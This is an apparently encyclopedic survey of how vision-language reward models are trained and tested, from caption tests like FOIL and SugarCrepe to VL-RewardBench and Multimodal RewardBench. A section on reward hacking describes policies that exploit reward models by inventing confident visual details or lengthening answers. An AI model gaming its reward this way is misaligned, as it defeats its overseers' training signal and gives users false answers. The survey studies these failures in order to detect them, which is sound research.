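# Adversarial Probes for Vision-Language and Multimodal Reward Models

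## What multimodal reward models are and how they are tested

A multimodal reward model scores another AI system's output against both the text of a request and an accompanying image, video or sound recording. The system being scored is typically a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written prompt and replies in text. Given a photograph and a question about it, the reward model either gives a candidate reply a numerical score or picks the better of two replies. Developers use reward models in place of human raters, who cost too much to grade every answer that a training run produces.

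In training, an algorithm adjusts a second model, the policy, so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. The reward model can also be used for Best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers to one prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes selection as the more recent of these two uses. Researchers also compare finished models by using a reward model to score their answers, so a flaw in the scoring can affect training, the answers users read and published rankings.

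### A cat on a laptop

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that favour detailed answers over correct ones. It prints in full one case that shows what can go wrong, taken from VL-RewardBench, a collection of 1,250 human-checked answer pairs. The photograph shows a black cat on a black laptop, and the prompt asks for the specifics of the image in meticulous detail.

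The first answer describes a black cat with white fur around its belly, sprawled on the keyboard of an open laptop, but does not mention the laptop's colour. The second answer describes the cat lounging on the laptop, "its fur in stark contrast to the silver computer", and adds a white patch on the chest and attentively perked ears. The human label marks the first answer as better.

The researchers prompted Phi-4-Multimodal, a vision-language model, to compare the two answers, and it chose the second. In its explanation, the model listed the cat's posture, the laptop's silver color and the attentive ears as missing from the first answer, although that answer does give the posture. When the researchers asked the same model to describe the photograph, it described the laptop as black. Given that description as a reference, it switched to the first answer, which was correct.

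### Learning from preference pairs

The cat item has the same format as the data that developers use to train reward models. A preference pair consists of an image $I$, a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that annotators preferred and an answer $y_l$ that they rejected. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) paid about $3,000 for 10,000 such comparisons in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They told crowdworkers to look first for hallucinations, which are claims about the image that it does not support, and to compare helpfulness only between answers without any.

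The reward model $r_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, then learns by minimising a pairwise logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(I,x,y_w) - r_\theta(I,x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula uses the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which takes $\sigma$ of the score difference as the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2 points. Training on the cat item would raise the plain answer's score relative to the silver one's.

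The image is an input to this formula, but nothing in the loss requires the score to depend on it. If the answers annotators prefer also tend to be longer or sound more careful, training can greatly reduce the loss using the wording alone. The model learns grounding, the dependence of a score or an answer on what the image shows, only as far as predicting the labels requires it.

### Scores, verdicts and steps

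The simplest reward model has a scalar output head. Developers take a vision-language model, remove the part that predicts the next word and attach a small layer that turns the model's internal state into one number. For the cat photograph, it would return two numbers and no reasons. The design of the small layer affects accuracy. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.2% to 76.5% by replacing a single linear layer with two layers and a non-linear function.

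A judge, by contrast, writes its verdict as text. It may be a general model with a suitable prompt, as Phi-4-Multimodal was, or a model trained for the job. The loss for a trained judge is $-\log \pi_\phi(w = l \mid p, I, x, y_a, y_b)$, where $p$ is the instruction, $l$ is the correct label ("A" or "B") and $\pi_\phi$ is the probability that the model assigns to writing that label. Many judges write out their reasoning first, which helps a human reader find mistakes, as the remark about the silver laptop does, but evidently does not prevent them.

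Zhang and colleagues compared the two forms using the same roughly 200,000 preference pairs. Their scalar model scored 75.6% on VL-RewardBench, against 71.4% for a judge that reasons at length, but the judge led on the benchmark's hallucination items, 85.7% to 78.4%. The judge also led on Multimodal RewardBench, a broader collection, by 76.8% to 70.0%, with its widest margins on coding and on safety and bias. Neither form looks like the safer choice on every test, but the scalar model takes much less compute to run, which matters a lot when a training run needs a score for every answer.

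Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, built one for problems such as geometry with a diagram. To label a step without human help, they cut the solution off after it, had a model complete the rest 16 times and recorded the share of completions that reached the right answer:

$$mc_i = \frac{\text{correct completions after step } i}{\text{sampled completions after step } i}$$

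A step counts as correct if $mc_i > 0$. This rule is lenient, because a step that misreads the diagram still gets a good label if one completion in 16 recovers and reaches the right answer. In use, the model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the answer's score is the average of these estimates. Averaging can dilute a visual error. If the silver answer were treated as five separate claims, and the model scored the colour 0 and the other four claims 1, the answer would still score 0.8.

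A reward model can also miss an error in a fluent step. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show VisualPRM rewarding a step that assumes a "cylindrical hole" that does not exist. They add that a low step score is ambiguous, since it may reflect bad reasoning in the solution or a misreading of the picture by either the policy or the reward model.

The three forms overlap in practice. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, treats the format of a reward and the unit it applies to as separate design choices. *VRPRM* (2025) combines a process reward model with written reasoning, and some scalar models write a critique before the output head produces a score.

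### Accuracy, benchmarks and probes

The standard measure for models that compare whole answers is pairwise accuracy, the share of $n$ test pairs on which the reward model agrees with the human label:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[r(I_i,x_i,y_{w,i}) > r(I_i,x_i,y_{l,i})\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For a judge, the condition is that the verdict names $y_w$. Random guessing scores 50% on average. Since judges may favour whichever answer comes first, *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) shuffled the order of the answers and took a majority vote over five runs.

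A result far below 50% means that the model leans towards the wrong answers. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 19.1% on the hallucination items of VL-RewardBench. But Li and colleagues selected those items because four small models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, had all misjudged them, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model judges ordinary pairs.

Process reward models need a different measure because they label individual steps. VisualPRM collected 26,950 human step labels and used the macro F1 score. For each label, F1 combines precision, the share of steps given that label that deserve it, with recall, the share of steps deserving the label that receive it. Macro F1 averages the scores for correct and incorrect steps, so a model cannot do well by calling every step correct.

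An ordinary benchmark samples typical cases to estimate how often a reward model errs. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is one example, with 5,211 prompts and answer pairs in six domains, including knowledge, reasoning and safety. The best models at its release scored 72%. A probe is narrower, with each item designed so that a reward model with one particular weakness gives a wrong score, or an unchanged score when the score should change.

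By that standard, the cat item is a rather poor probe. Its two answers differ in the colour claim, but also in where they place the white patch, what they say about the ears, length (21 words against 29) and polish. To isolate the colour, a tester would change "silver" to "black" in the second answer, leave every other word alone and see whether the score changed.

### Three readings of one wrong verdict

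The verdict on the cat photograph is consistent with at least three failures, which can occur together. The judge may have rewarded invented content by counting "silver" as a detail in the answer's favour. It may have scored the answers without using the image, since a silver laptop is plausible from the text alone. Or it may have given more weight to fluent, detailed text than to a contradiction it could detect. Phi-4-Multimodal's own description of the laptop as black favours the third explanation, but that description came from a separate request, and a model that identifies a colour when describing an image may still ignore it when comparing answers.

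Changing the photograph while keeping the text fixed better distinguishes the possibilities. The expected responses below are derived from the definition of grounding, not measured.

| Photograph supplied | Status of the two answers | Response of a well-grounded reward model |
|---|---|---|
| The original | The plain one is true, the detailed one false | Scores the plain answer higher |
| None | Unknown | Has no basis for preferring either on correctness |
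| A bowl of fruit | Both false | Gives both much lower scores |
| The original with the laptop recoloured silver | The plain one is still true, and the colour claim is now true | Raises the detailed answer's score and leaves the plain one's about where it was |

Withholding the photograph tests whether the model's verdict depends on it. If the detailed answer wins both with and without the photograph, the photograph did not decide the outcome. Accuracy over a whole test set without images is called the blind baseline. A high baseline can result from a flaw in the test set as much as in the model, since the wording of the answers may reveal the labels. Withholding the photograph also doesn't show whether the model extracts nothing from it or extracts the colour but gives more weight to the answer's style.

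Replacing the original image with an unrelated one, such as a bowl of fruit, keeps the input in its normal form and detects a model that responds to the presence of an image but not to its content. This test works best with models that give scalar scores, because a judge that must choose between two descriptions has no correct answer when both are false.

Recolouring the laptop is a counterfactual edit, a change to the image that makes a false claim true or a true claim false while the text stays the same. The plain answer names no colour and is true of both photographs, so a change in the gap between the scores should come from how the judge treats the word "silver". A careful tester would first correct what the detailed answer says about the white patch and check that the edit left no visible traces. Suppose annotators would prefer the detailed answer once the laptop is silver. A judge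 that picks the detailed answer both times is then right half the time, which is no better than chance, but it would score 100% on a benchmark containing only the silver version.

### Why training finds what an average hides

Reward hacking means gaining a higher reward without doing the intended task better. With a multimodal reward model, a policy could do this by adding confident visual details whether or not they are in the picture. The usual training objective, which Sun and colleagues also used, asks the policy $\pi$ to maximise

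$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(I,x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}\big)$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$ and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Nothing in the first term separates a point earned by accuracy from a point earned by an invented colour.

A reward model with high pairwise accuracy can still often select flawed answers. Suppose 5% of a policy's answers contain an invented colour, and the reward model ranks every such answer above every answer without one but makes no other mistakes. On random pairs of these answers, it errs only when exactly one has the flaw, which happens 9.5% of the time, so its pairwise accuracy is 90.5%. In Best-of-N selection, it picks a flawed answer whenever there is at least one among the N. The chance of that is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%, with 8 answers and 96% with 64.

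Training has a similar effect. At the optimum of the objective above, the policy's probability for an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)\,e^{r/\beta}$. If the invented colour adds 0.5 to an otherwise equal score and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of flawed answers grow by a factor of about 148, and their share rises from 5% to 89%. A larger $\beta$ would limit this shift, but it would also limit real improvement.

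Accuracy measures a reward model only on the pairs in the test set, and a policy under training moves away from those pairs towards whatever scores well. Even on a fixed test set, an average can hide large differences between categories. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports nearly the same average across the three categories of VL-RewardBench for Skywork-VL-Reward (68.8%) and IXC-2.5-Reward (68.6%), but on the hallucination items they score 79.8% and 65.3%. The averages alone would not show that IXC-2.5-Reward is much worse at detecting the kind of error in the cat item.

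In their first experiments, Sun and colleagues found that the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the answers of the policy being trained. They attributed this to poor alignment between vision and language in the model they had built the reward model from. They also observed that training tended to make answers longer, and that longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations. Even so, according to *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), research on reward hacking remained largely text-only and had not examined what changes when correctness depends on the image.

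Detecting reward hacking requires a second measure that the policy was not trained to raise. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text-only study, scores the same answers with the training reward and with a stricter reference, the unanimous verdict of three leading models from different developers, and treats the gap between the two as the sign of hacking. Applying this method to images is harder because the reference models must also read the picture correctly. A panel that shared Phi-4-Multimodal's preference for detail would show no gap in the silver laptop example.

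## Early image-based rewards and caption tests (2017–2023)

Before "multimodal reward model" was a common term, researchers faced the same problem in image captioning, where a system writes a sentence about a picture and something has to grade the sentence. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested in these years, so the scores don't show how well current systems read images, but the test designs remain more useful.

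### One wrong noun

By 2017, researchers had good reason to distrust high scores on image tasks. Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, cite earlier work showing that a system could answer almost half the questions in a popular visual question-answering dataset from their wording alone. They responded with FOIL, a dataset of photographs with captions that each contain exactly one mistake.

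The researchers started from COCO, a set of everyday photographs with at least five human captions each. They paired nouns from the same broad category, such as "bicycle" and "motorcycle", and replaced one with the other in a correct caption. At least two of the human captions had to mention the original object, and COCO's object labels for the photograph could not include the replacement. The training captions used 256 word pairs and the test captions a different 216, so a model could not rely on memorised swaps. A captioning system then estimated how probable each wrong caption was given the image, and the researchers kept the most probable ones. This reduced the test candidates from about 1.1 million to 99,480.

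The first task was to decide whether a caption was correct. A model that saw only the text scored 55.6%, against 50% for guessing. The best model with access to the image scored 64.1%, and people reached 92.9% by majority vote. The best model accepted 91.9% of the correct captions but caught only 36.4% of the wrong ones. Models failed more often when the two nouns were close in meaning or very common.

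*FOIL* also tested whether models could find the wrong word in a caption and then correct it. When only the nouns were candidates, the best model found the wrong one 38.8% of the time, compared with 23.3% by chance. *FOIL* covers only nouns for common objects, and a few of its inserted errors are debatable. For example, every annotator accepted a caption that put a cat next to an "opened keyboard" instead of an opened laptop. *FINEMATCH* (2024) used broader versions of both tasks that also included errors in attributes, relations and numbers.

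### A similarity score that needs no reference caption

Most caption metrics of the time compared a new caption with human ones and never looked at the picture. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, replaced the human captions with CLIP, a model that had learned from 400 million image-caption pairs on the web. CLIP turns an image into a vector $v$ and a caption into a vector $c$, and its training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, with negative values set to zero and the rest multiplied by 2.5:

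$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

The formula can in theory return 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) points out, but Hessel and colleagues mostly saw cosines between 0 and 0.4, which give scores between 0 and 1.

For each of 32,000 images in FOIL, CLIPScore scored a correct caption and its altered version, and it ranked the correct one higher 87.2% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 64.1% above, because choosing between two captions is easier than judging one alone, but choosing between two is closer to what a reward model does. BERTScore, a text-only metric, did slightly better, reaching 88.6% with one human caption for comparison and 92.1% with four, but CLIPScore needed no human captions.

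In other tests in the same work, CLIPScore picked the right one of two human captions 99.3% of the time when the other was wrong for the image, but agreed with people's preference only 56.5% of the time when both were correct. The researchers also ran an early form of the swapped-image check on clip-art scenes. With the images shuffled so they no longer matched the captions, the metric's accuracy was 53%, about the same as always picking the longer caption. It did much better with the right images, so it was evidently using them.

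CLIPScore remained in use as a caption metric, and *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes it as one. More important for later work, Hessel and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting CLIPScore as a reinforcement learning reward for systems that write literal captions.

### Training captioners on the score

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho et al., 2022) used CLIP as a reward to encourage more specific captions. The usual reward at the time was CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions, and human captions often mention only the most prominent objects.

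Their captioner first learned from human captions and then trained on the reward. For each image $I$, it wrote one caption by always taking the most probable next word ($\hat c_{\text{greedy}}$) and another by a wider search ($\hat c_{\text{beam}}$). The update was approximately

$$\big(R(I,\hat c_{\text{beam}}) - R(I,\hat c_{\text{greedy}})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\hat c_{\text{beam}} \mid I)$$

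where $R$ is the reward and $P_\theta$ the captioner's probability for a caption. If the searched caption scored higher, the update made it more likely. The formula has no penalty for drifting away from the captioner's original way of writing.

The captioner trained with the CLIP reward produced degenerate text. Its description of a photograph of parked aircraft ended in "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". For another photograph, where all five human captions describe a single elephant, its caption included "two adult adult and baby elephant" and ended in "motion stance ear stance". The CIDEr-trained captioner also described two elephants, so the miscount is not specific to the CLIP reward. CLIP had learned to match images with captions, not to write sentences, and its score did not rule out strings of loosely relevant words.

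To repair this, Cho and colleagues damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. They then fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder together with a small added network, which learned to estimate the probability $g(c)$ that a caption was grammatical. The new reward was

$$R(I,c) = 2 \cdot \text{CLIPScore}(I,c) + g(c)$$

| Reward used in training | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Correct image retrieved first |
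|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore plus grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

The last column shows how often a search model, given only the caption, ranked the right photograph first. Human captions scored 29.5%, well below the garbled captions. But the search model was a version of CLIP, so a caption that exploits CLIP's scoring should do well in this test whether or not a person could use it.

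Grammar mostly recovered, though one caption still described a lone zebra as "standing together". The grammar term has no access to the image, so it can't penalize a fluent caption for being false. Any check on truth still had to come from CLIPScore.

The other evaluations were also poorly suited to detecting false content. One counted how many words from annotators' descriptions appeared in a caption, so an invented object did not lower the score. The captioner with the garbled text scored highest for objects on this measure. Human raters preferred the grammar version to the CIDEr version by 51.0% to 30.8%, with the rest ties, but its lead over a captioner trained only to imitate human captions was smaller (49.0% to 41.8%). The raters compared captions for 50 images and were not asked separately about hallucination.

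### Wrong captions that read oddly

Newer caption tests checked whether models understood how the parts of a scene fit together, such as who is wearing white and who is wearing black. Their designers generated the wrong captions using rules that replaced, swapped or shuffled words. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that these rules often produced captions like "The grass is eating the horse", which anyone can reject without seeing the image.

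Two text-only models showed that caption tests could often be answered without the image. Vera rated how plausible a statement was, and the other model rated grammar. Whichever caption scored higher counted as the model's answer. On nine of ten tasks from three existing tests (CREPE, ARO and VL-CheckList), the better text-only model beat all 17 CLIP models tested. On ARO's task of matching attributes to objects, Vera scored 82.6% and the best CLIP model 63.4%. The exception was VL-CheckList's object task, where the best CLIP model scored 87.9% and the better text-only model 82.5%. FOIL was not among the ten tasks, but its low text-only baseline suggests that it suffered less from the problem.

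SugarCrepe, their replacement, makes the two captions equally plausible in three stages. ChatGPT first rewrites a correct COCO caption into a wrong one, with instructions to keep it fluent and sensible. People then check each result against the image and discard rewrites that happen to be true. The last stage removes what bias remains. For each pair $i$, with correct caption $T_i^p$ and wrong caption $T_i^n$, both blind models $M_1$ and $M_2$ supply a score gap:

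$$g_i^{(k)} = M_k(T_i^p) - M_k(T_i^n), \qquad k = 1,2$$

The two gaps place the pair on a square running from −1 to 1 in each direction, which the researchers divided into a 100 × 100 grid. They matched each cell with the one directly across the center and discarded pairs at random from the fuller cell until both held the same number. If 40 pairs have gaps near (0.3, 0.2) and 10 have gaps near (−0.3, −0.2), the procedure keeps 10 of each, and both blind models are right on exactly half of those 20 pairs.

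On the remaining 7,512 examples, the blind models scored between 49.2% and 50.0% on every category, while people scored 97% or more. CLIP models did well when the wrong caption replaced an object (up to 96.9%) but poorly when it swapped two objects already in the scene (67.5% at best).

SugarCrepe also showed that a popular remedy helped less than it had appeared to. Some researchers had been training CLIP on rule-made wrong captions to improve its understanding of scenes. Adding replaced-word captions to training raised accuracy from 77.1% to 94.5%, nearly the human level, on a matching test built by the old rules. On SugarCrepe's replacement items, accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 88.3%. Hsieh and colleagues concluded that the models had largely learned to recognise the quirks of rule-made text. This seems right, since the training captions and the older test shared a flaw, and most of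 the gain disappeared when the flaw was removed from the test.

SugarCrepe balances its captions against only two text models. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that other cues may remain, and a different text-only model might detect one. The same worry about text-only cues arose with trained reward models in 2025. Ageing test sets are another problem.

### Captions and facts for the reward model

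These problems also appeared in reinforcement learning from human feedback with LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues describe as the first vision-language model trained this way. In their first experiments, the reward model missed hallucinations. It had started as a copy of a model from the same family as the policy, so it could easily share the policy's misreadings and reward them.

The standard defence was to collect fresh human comparisons throughout training, but this was expensive, and Sun and colleagues doubted that more comparisons would improve the reward model's visual perception. Instead, they gave the reward model reference text alongside the image, question and answer. The text was five human captions from COCO or, for questions from the A-OKVQA dataset, three written explanations of the correct answer. The reward model received it both when training on the preference pairs and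 when scoring the policy's outputs.

The method replaces part of a visual check with a comparison of texts, which suited a model with strong language skills and weak vision. However, the comparison can't check details that the captions omit. If five people describe a cat on a laptop and none mentions the laptop's colour, an answer that calls the laptop silver contradicts nothing in the captions.

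The full method also gave 2 points for a correct choice on a question with a known answer. It penalized length by multiplying the answer's share of an 896-token limit (a token is a word or part of one) by 10 points, or by 40 points for detailed descriptions. A 200-token description therefore lost about 8.9 points. For complex reasoning questions, longer answers received a small bonus instead.

### What MMHal-Bench measured

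To test for hallucination, Sun and colleagues wrote MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions chosen because an earlier LLaVA model hallucinated on them. One question is whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry, though the image shows no jam. GPT-4's public interface accepted only text at the time, so it graded the answers using a list of objects in each image and a human-written answer. In a check on two models, it agreed with people 94% of the time about whether an answer contained a hallucination.

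Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general answer quality, from 86.3 to 93.4, but left its MMHal-Bench score at 1.8. Sun and colleagues attributed this to the policy exploiting the reward model with longer answers. The full method scored 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench and 2.1 on MMHal-Bench, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the captions from that of the other terms.

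The detailed results are less encouraging. "Supervised" below means the model after training on improved example answers, before any reinforcement learning.

| Model | MMHal-Bench score | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller (7B), supervised | 1.76 | 67% |
| Smaller (7B), full method | 2.05 | 68% |
| Larger (13B), supervised | 2.43 | 55% |
| Larger (13B), full method | 2.53 | 57% |

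The scores rose while the hallucination rates stayed flat, since a difference of one or two percentage points is only one or two questions out of 96. The scores probably rose because the grading instructions asked GPT-4 to consider informativeness as well as hallucination, so a model could score higher by saying more. The paper's claim that the method "effectively minimizes hallucinated outputs" is hard to reconcile with these rates. The original LLaVA models hallucinated on 76% and 84% of the questions, and most of the reduction from those rates had come from the better example answers.

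One answer that the paper presents as an example of greater helpfulness has the same ambiguity. Asked where a photograph was taken, the trained model named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and said that a large sign gave the airport's name. The human-written answer mentions only a slogan welcoming people to Houston.

### Expectations at the end of 2023

These researchers were fairly optimistic that better data and extra facts would reduce the problem. Sun and colleagues blamed hallucination on flawed machine-written training examples and on imitation learning, which trains a model to guess about things it cannot make out. They expected reinforcement learning to help by encouraging models to express uncertainty. Hsieh and colleagues were more doubtful about existing remedies and called for new training methods, but they had shown that careful filtering could remove a known text cue from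 a test.

None of these tests directly measured a reward model trained on human preferences. FOIL and SugarCrepe tested whether models could match captions to images, and MMHal-Bench graded the answers of trained policies. The evidence that LLaVA-RLHF's first reward model rewarded hallucination was indirect, because it came from the outputs of the policy trained with that model.

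## Benchmarks of preferred and rejected answers (2024–2026)

The first benchmarks that directly tested multimodal judges appeared in 2024. They used pairs of whole answers from vision-language models, with a human label for the better one, instead of captions with one swapped word. These pairs are much closer to what a reward model judges in practice, but the two answers usually differ in several ways at once.

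### General models as judges

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) gathered 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 existing datasets, including photographs, charts and mathematics problems. Six vision-language models wrote about 17,000 answers, and six of the researchers judged them under instructions to ignore length. The team then gave models three tasks: scoring one answer from 1 to 5, picking the better of two answers or declaring a tie, and ranking a batch of answers.

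GPT-4V, the strongest judge, agreed with the human choice on 77.3% of pairs excluding ties and 63.6% including them. It did less well at scoring single answers, where its scores had a 0.49 correlation with human scores. Gemini's correlation was only 0.30, mainly because it gave most answers about 4 points. Scores this similar provide little information for training that grades answers one at a time.

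Annotators looked for hallucinations in the judges' own written analyses, and the researchers put the flagged cases into a separate "hard" set, along with verdicts that contradicted human preferences. This tests whether a judge invents things itself. The benchmark has no group of answers with invented content to test whether a judge notices when another model does so.

Extra reasoning steps about the image reduced these hallucinations but made the verdicts less accurate. Across ten datasets, GPT-4V's accuracy on pairs including ties fell from 68.3% to 56.3%, and Gemini's from 60.9% to 29.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early misreading of the image can affect the verdict.

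Another experiment in the paper, closer to a probe, used GPT-4, without access to the images, to lengthen answers while keeping their meaning. GPT-4V then scored the answers 0.6 points higher on average and Gemini 0.75 higher, on a scale with a range of four points.

### Building VL-RewardBench

In November 2024, Li and colleagues released VL-RewardBench. They argued that earlier tests relied on preference labels from AI models, which have their own biases, or on questions too simple to separate strong models. Of the benchmark's 1,250 pairs, 749 test for hallucination, 318 test reasoning and 183 cover general requests.

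The general and hallucination pairs came from five existing preference datasets. The general group uses a human-verified part of VLFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4V, and WildVision, which records the votes of people using an online demo. The hallucination group mixes planted errors with natural ones. POVID contains rejected answers made by injecting errors into accurate image descriptions, while RLAIF-V and RLHF-V contain answers that models wrote. People labeled the answers in RLHF-V, and an automatic system that breaks each answer into parts labeled those in RLAIF-V.

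Li and colleagues used four small models, of about 7 billion parameters each, to find difficult pairs. Each model judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order, and its majority verdict counted. The team kept only the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong.

People then checked the remaining pairs. They discarded pairs with wrong labels, two incorrect answers, or two correct answers that differed only in style, along with pairs that had poor images or questions requiring rare expertise. This removed three quarters of the pairs and left 932, which suggests that the filter had collected many bad or doubtful labels along with the hard cases.

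The annotators also recorded the errors in the rejected answers. Of 895 error tags, 531 concern the existence of an object, 184 the recognition of things such as text, position or faces, 69 visual attributes, 60 counting and 51 other errors. VL-RewardBench therefore mostly tests whether a judge notices that an answer is wrong about which objects are in the picture. Attribute errors, such as the silver laptop, make up less than 8% of the tags.

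The reasoning pairs took a different route and did not go through the small-model filter. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions from MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, and MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. The researchers paired two answers only if their word counts $l_1$ and $l_2$ satisfied

$$\frac{|l_1-l_2|}{\min(l_1,l_2)} < 0.1$$

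so an answer of 100 words could be paired with one of up to 109. This produced 1,204 candidate pairs. GPT-4o drafted a label and a rationale for each, and people checked the draft against the official answer. If both answers were correct, the label went to the one with more complete and logical reasoning. GPT-4o thus wrote some of the answers, drafted the labels and was later among the judges under test. The human check limits any advantage this gave it, but probably doesn't remove it.

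### Launch scores and the claim about perception

Li and colleagues tested 16 models. The table gives five of them, with accuracy in percent.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | All pairs | Mean of the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
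| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 |

The last two columns differ because hallucination pairs make up 60% of the benchmark. A one-point gain in accuracy on those pairs raises accuracy over all pairs by 0.6 points but the mean of the group accuracies by only 0.33. Li and colleagues recommend the mean for this reason.

An analysis of the errors found that judges fail mainly at basic perception and less at reasoning. GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9% of the pairs that depended on whether an object was present, and Qwen2-VL-7B misjudged 80.9% of those that depended on recognition. The average error rate of the analysed models on reasoning pairs was 41.8%.

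This comparison is weak because only the perception pairs had passed through the small-model filter. In Li and colleagues' control experiment, the Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly sampled pairs with the same mix of tasks, which shows how much selection matters. The launch scores don't consistently support the conclusion either, since Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 72.5% on hallucination and 64.2% on reasoning. The benchmark shows that many judges, including some large ones, miss visible errors in hard cases, but it is much weaker evidence on whether perception is their main weakness on ordinary answers.

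Li and colleagues also tested whether a judge's VL-RewardBench score predicts how useful it is for selecting answers. Two small policies each wrote eight answers to questions from MMMU-Pro, and six judges selected the best. Judges with higher VL-RewardBench accuracy produced larger gains, with correlations of 0.946 and 0.914 for the two policies. With GPT-4o selecting, one policy's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. These results are strong, but they come from only six judges, and MMMU-Pro also supplied some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning questions. A judge that can solve MMMU-Pro questions itself would do well on both the benchmark and the selection task, so the experiment doesn't establish that a judge with a high score on the hallucination questions will select answers with fewer hallucinations.

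GPT-4o's mean score rose from 60.3% to 62.7% when it voted seven times on each pair instead of once, but voting five times lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's score by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6. If a judge tends to pick the wrong answer on a pair, more votes mostly make the wrong verdict more likely.

### Separating correctness from preference

Multimodal RewardBench, which Yasunaga and colleagues released in February 2025, is broader and has no small-model filter. Its 5,211 pairs fall into six domains: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety, and short questions about images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest, both at 72.0% overall, followed by GPT-4o at 71.5%.

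For knowledge and mathematics questions, the researchers sampled ten answers from one model and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, which reduces differences in style. Specialists then read the reasoning behind the correct answers, and the researchers dropped about 40% of the remaining items because that reasoning was flawed. For many of the short questions, the two answers are just different choices or numbers, so they hardly differ in style.

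No domain specifically tests hallucination; the closest is general correctness, which has 623 pairs of long captions and replies to instructions. Three annotators marked each answer as correct or incorrect, checking for major errors in image recognition, reasoning and factual knowledge. They also counted major omissions as errors, so "this is a photo of a person" would fail as a detailed caption. Rejected answers in this domain can therefore contain false content or lack important content, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

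The best judge reached 63.5% on general correctness, compared with 87.2% on the short questions. The images and questions differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the gap fits the idea that an error is easier to catch when it is the whole answer than when it is part of a long description.

The general preference domain has 654 pairs in which both answers were correct or both were incorrect, and annotators chose the one they liked better. All eight judges in the paper agreed with people more often on these pairs than on general correctness. GPT-4o scored 69.0% on preference and 62.6% on correctness, and the 90B Llama model scored 68.4% and 60.0%. The two domains use different pairs, so this comparison is imperfect. But a reward model is a risky training signal if it is better at predicting which of two equally correct answers people will prefer than at predicting which answer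 is true.

Yasunaga and colleagues tested only prompted judges, because few scalar multimodal reward models were publicly available at the time.

### Ranking several answers at once

In the same month, *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training set of 120,000 human-annotated comparisons and a small benchmark drawn from it. More than 50 annotators rated answers on helpfulness, ethical considerations and faithfulness, meaning how accurately an answer describes the objects, attributes and relationships in the image. They then ranked the answers overall.

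MM-RLHF-RewardBench takes ten examples from each category of this dataset, which yields 170 pairs. It reports ordinary pairwise accuracy and a stricter measure, ACC+, which gives credit for an example only if the model orders every pair in it correctly. If $P_j$ is the set of pairs for example $j$, and there are $m$ examples,

$$\text{ACC+} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\;\prod_{(w,l)\in P_j}\mathbb{1}\big[r(y_w) > r(y_l)\big]$$

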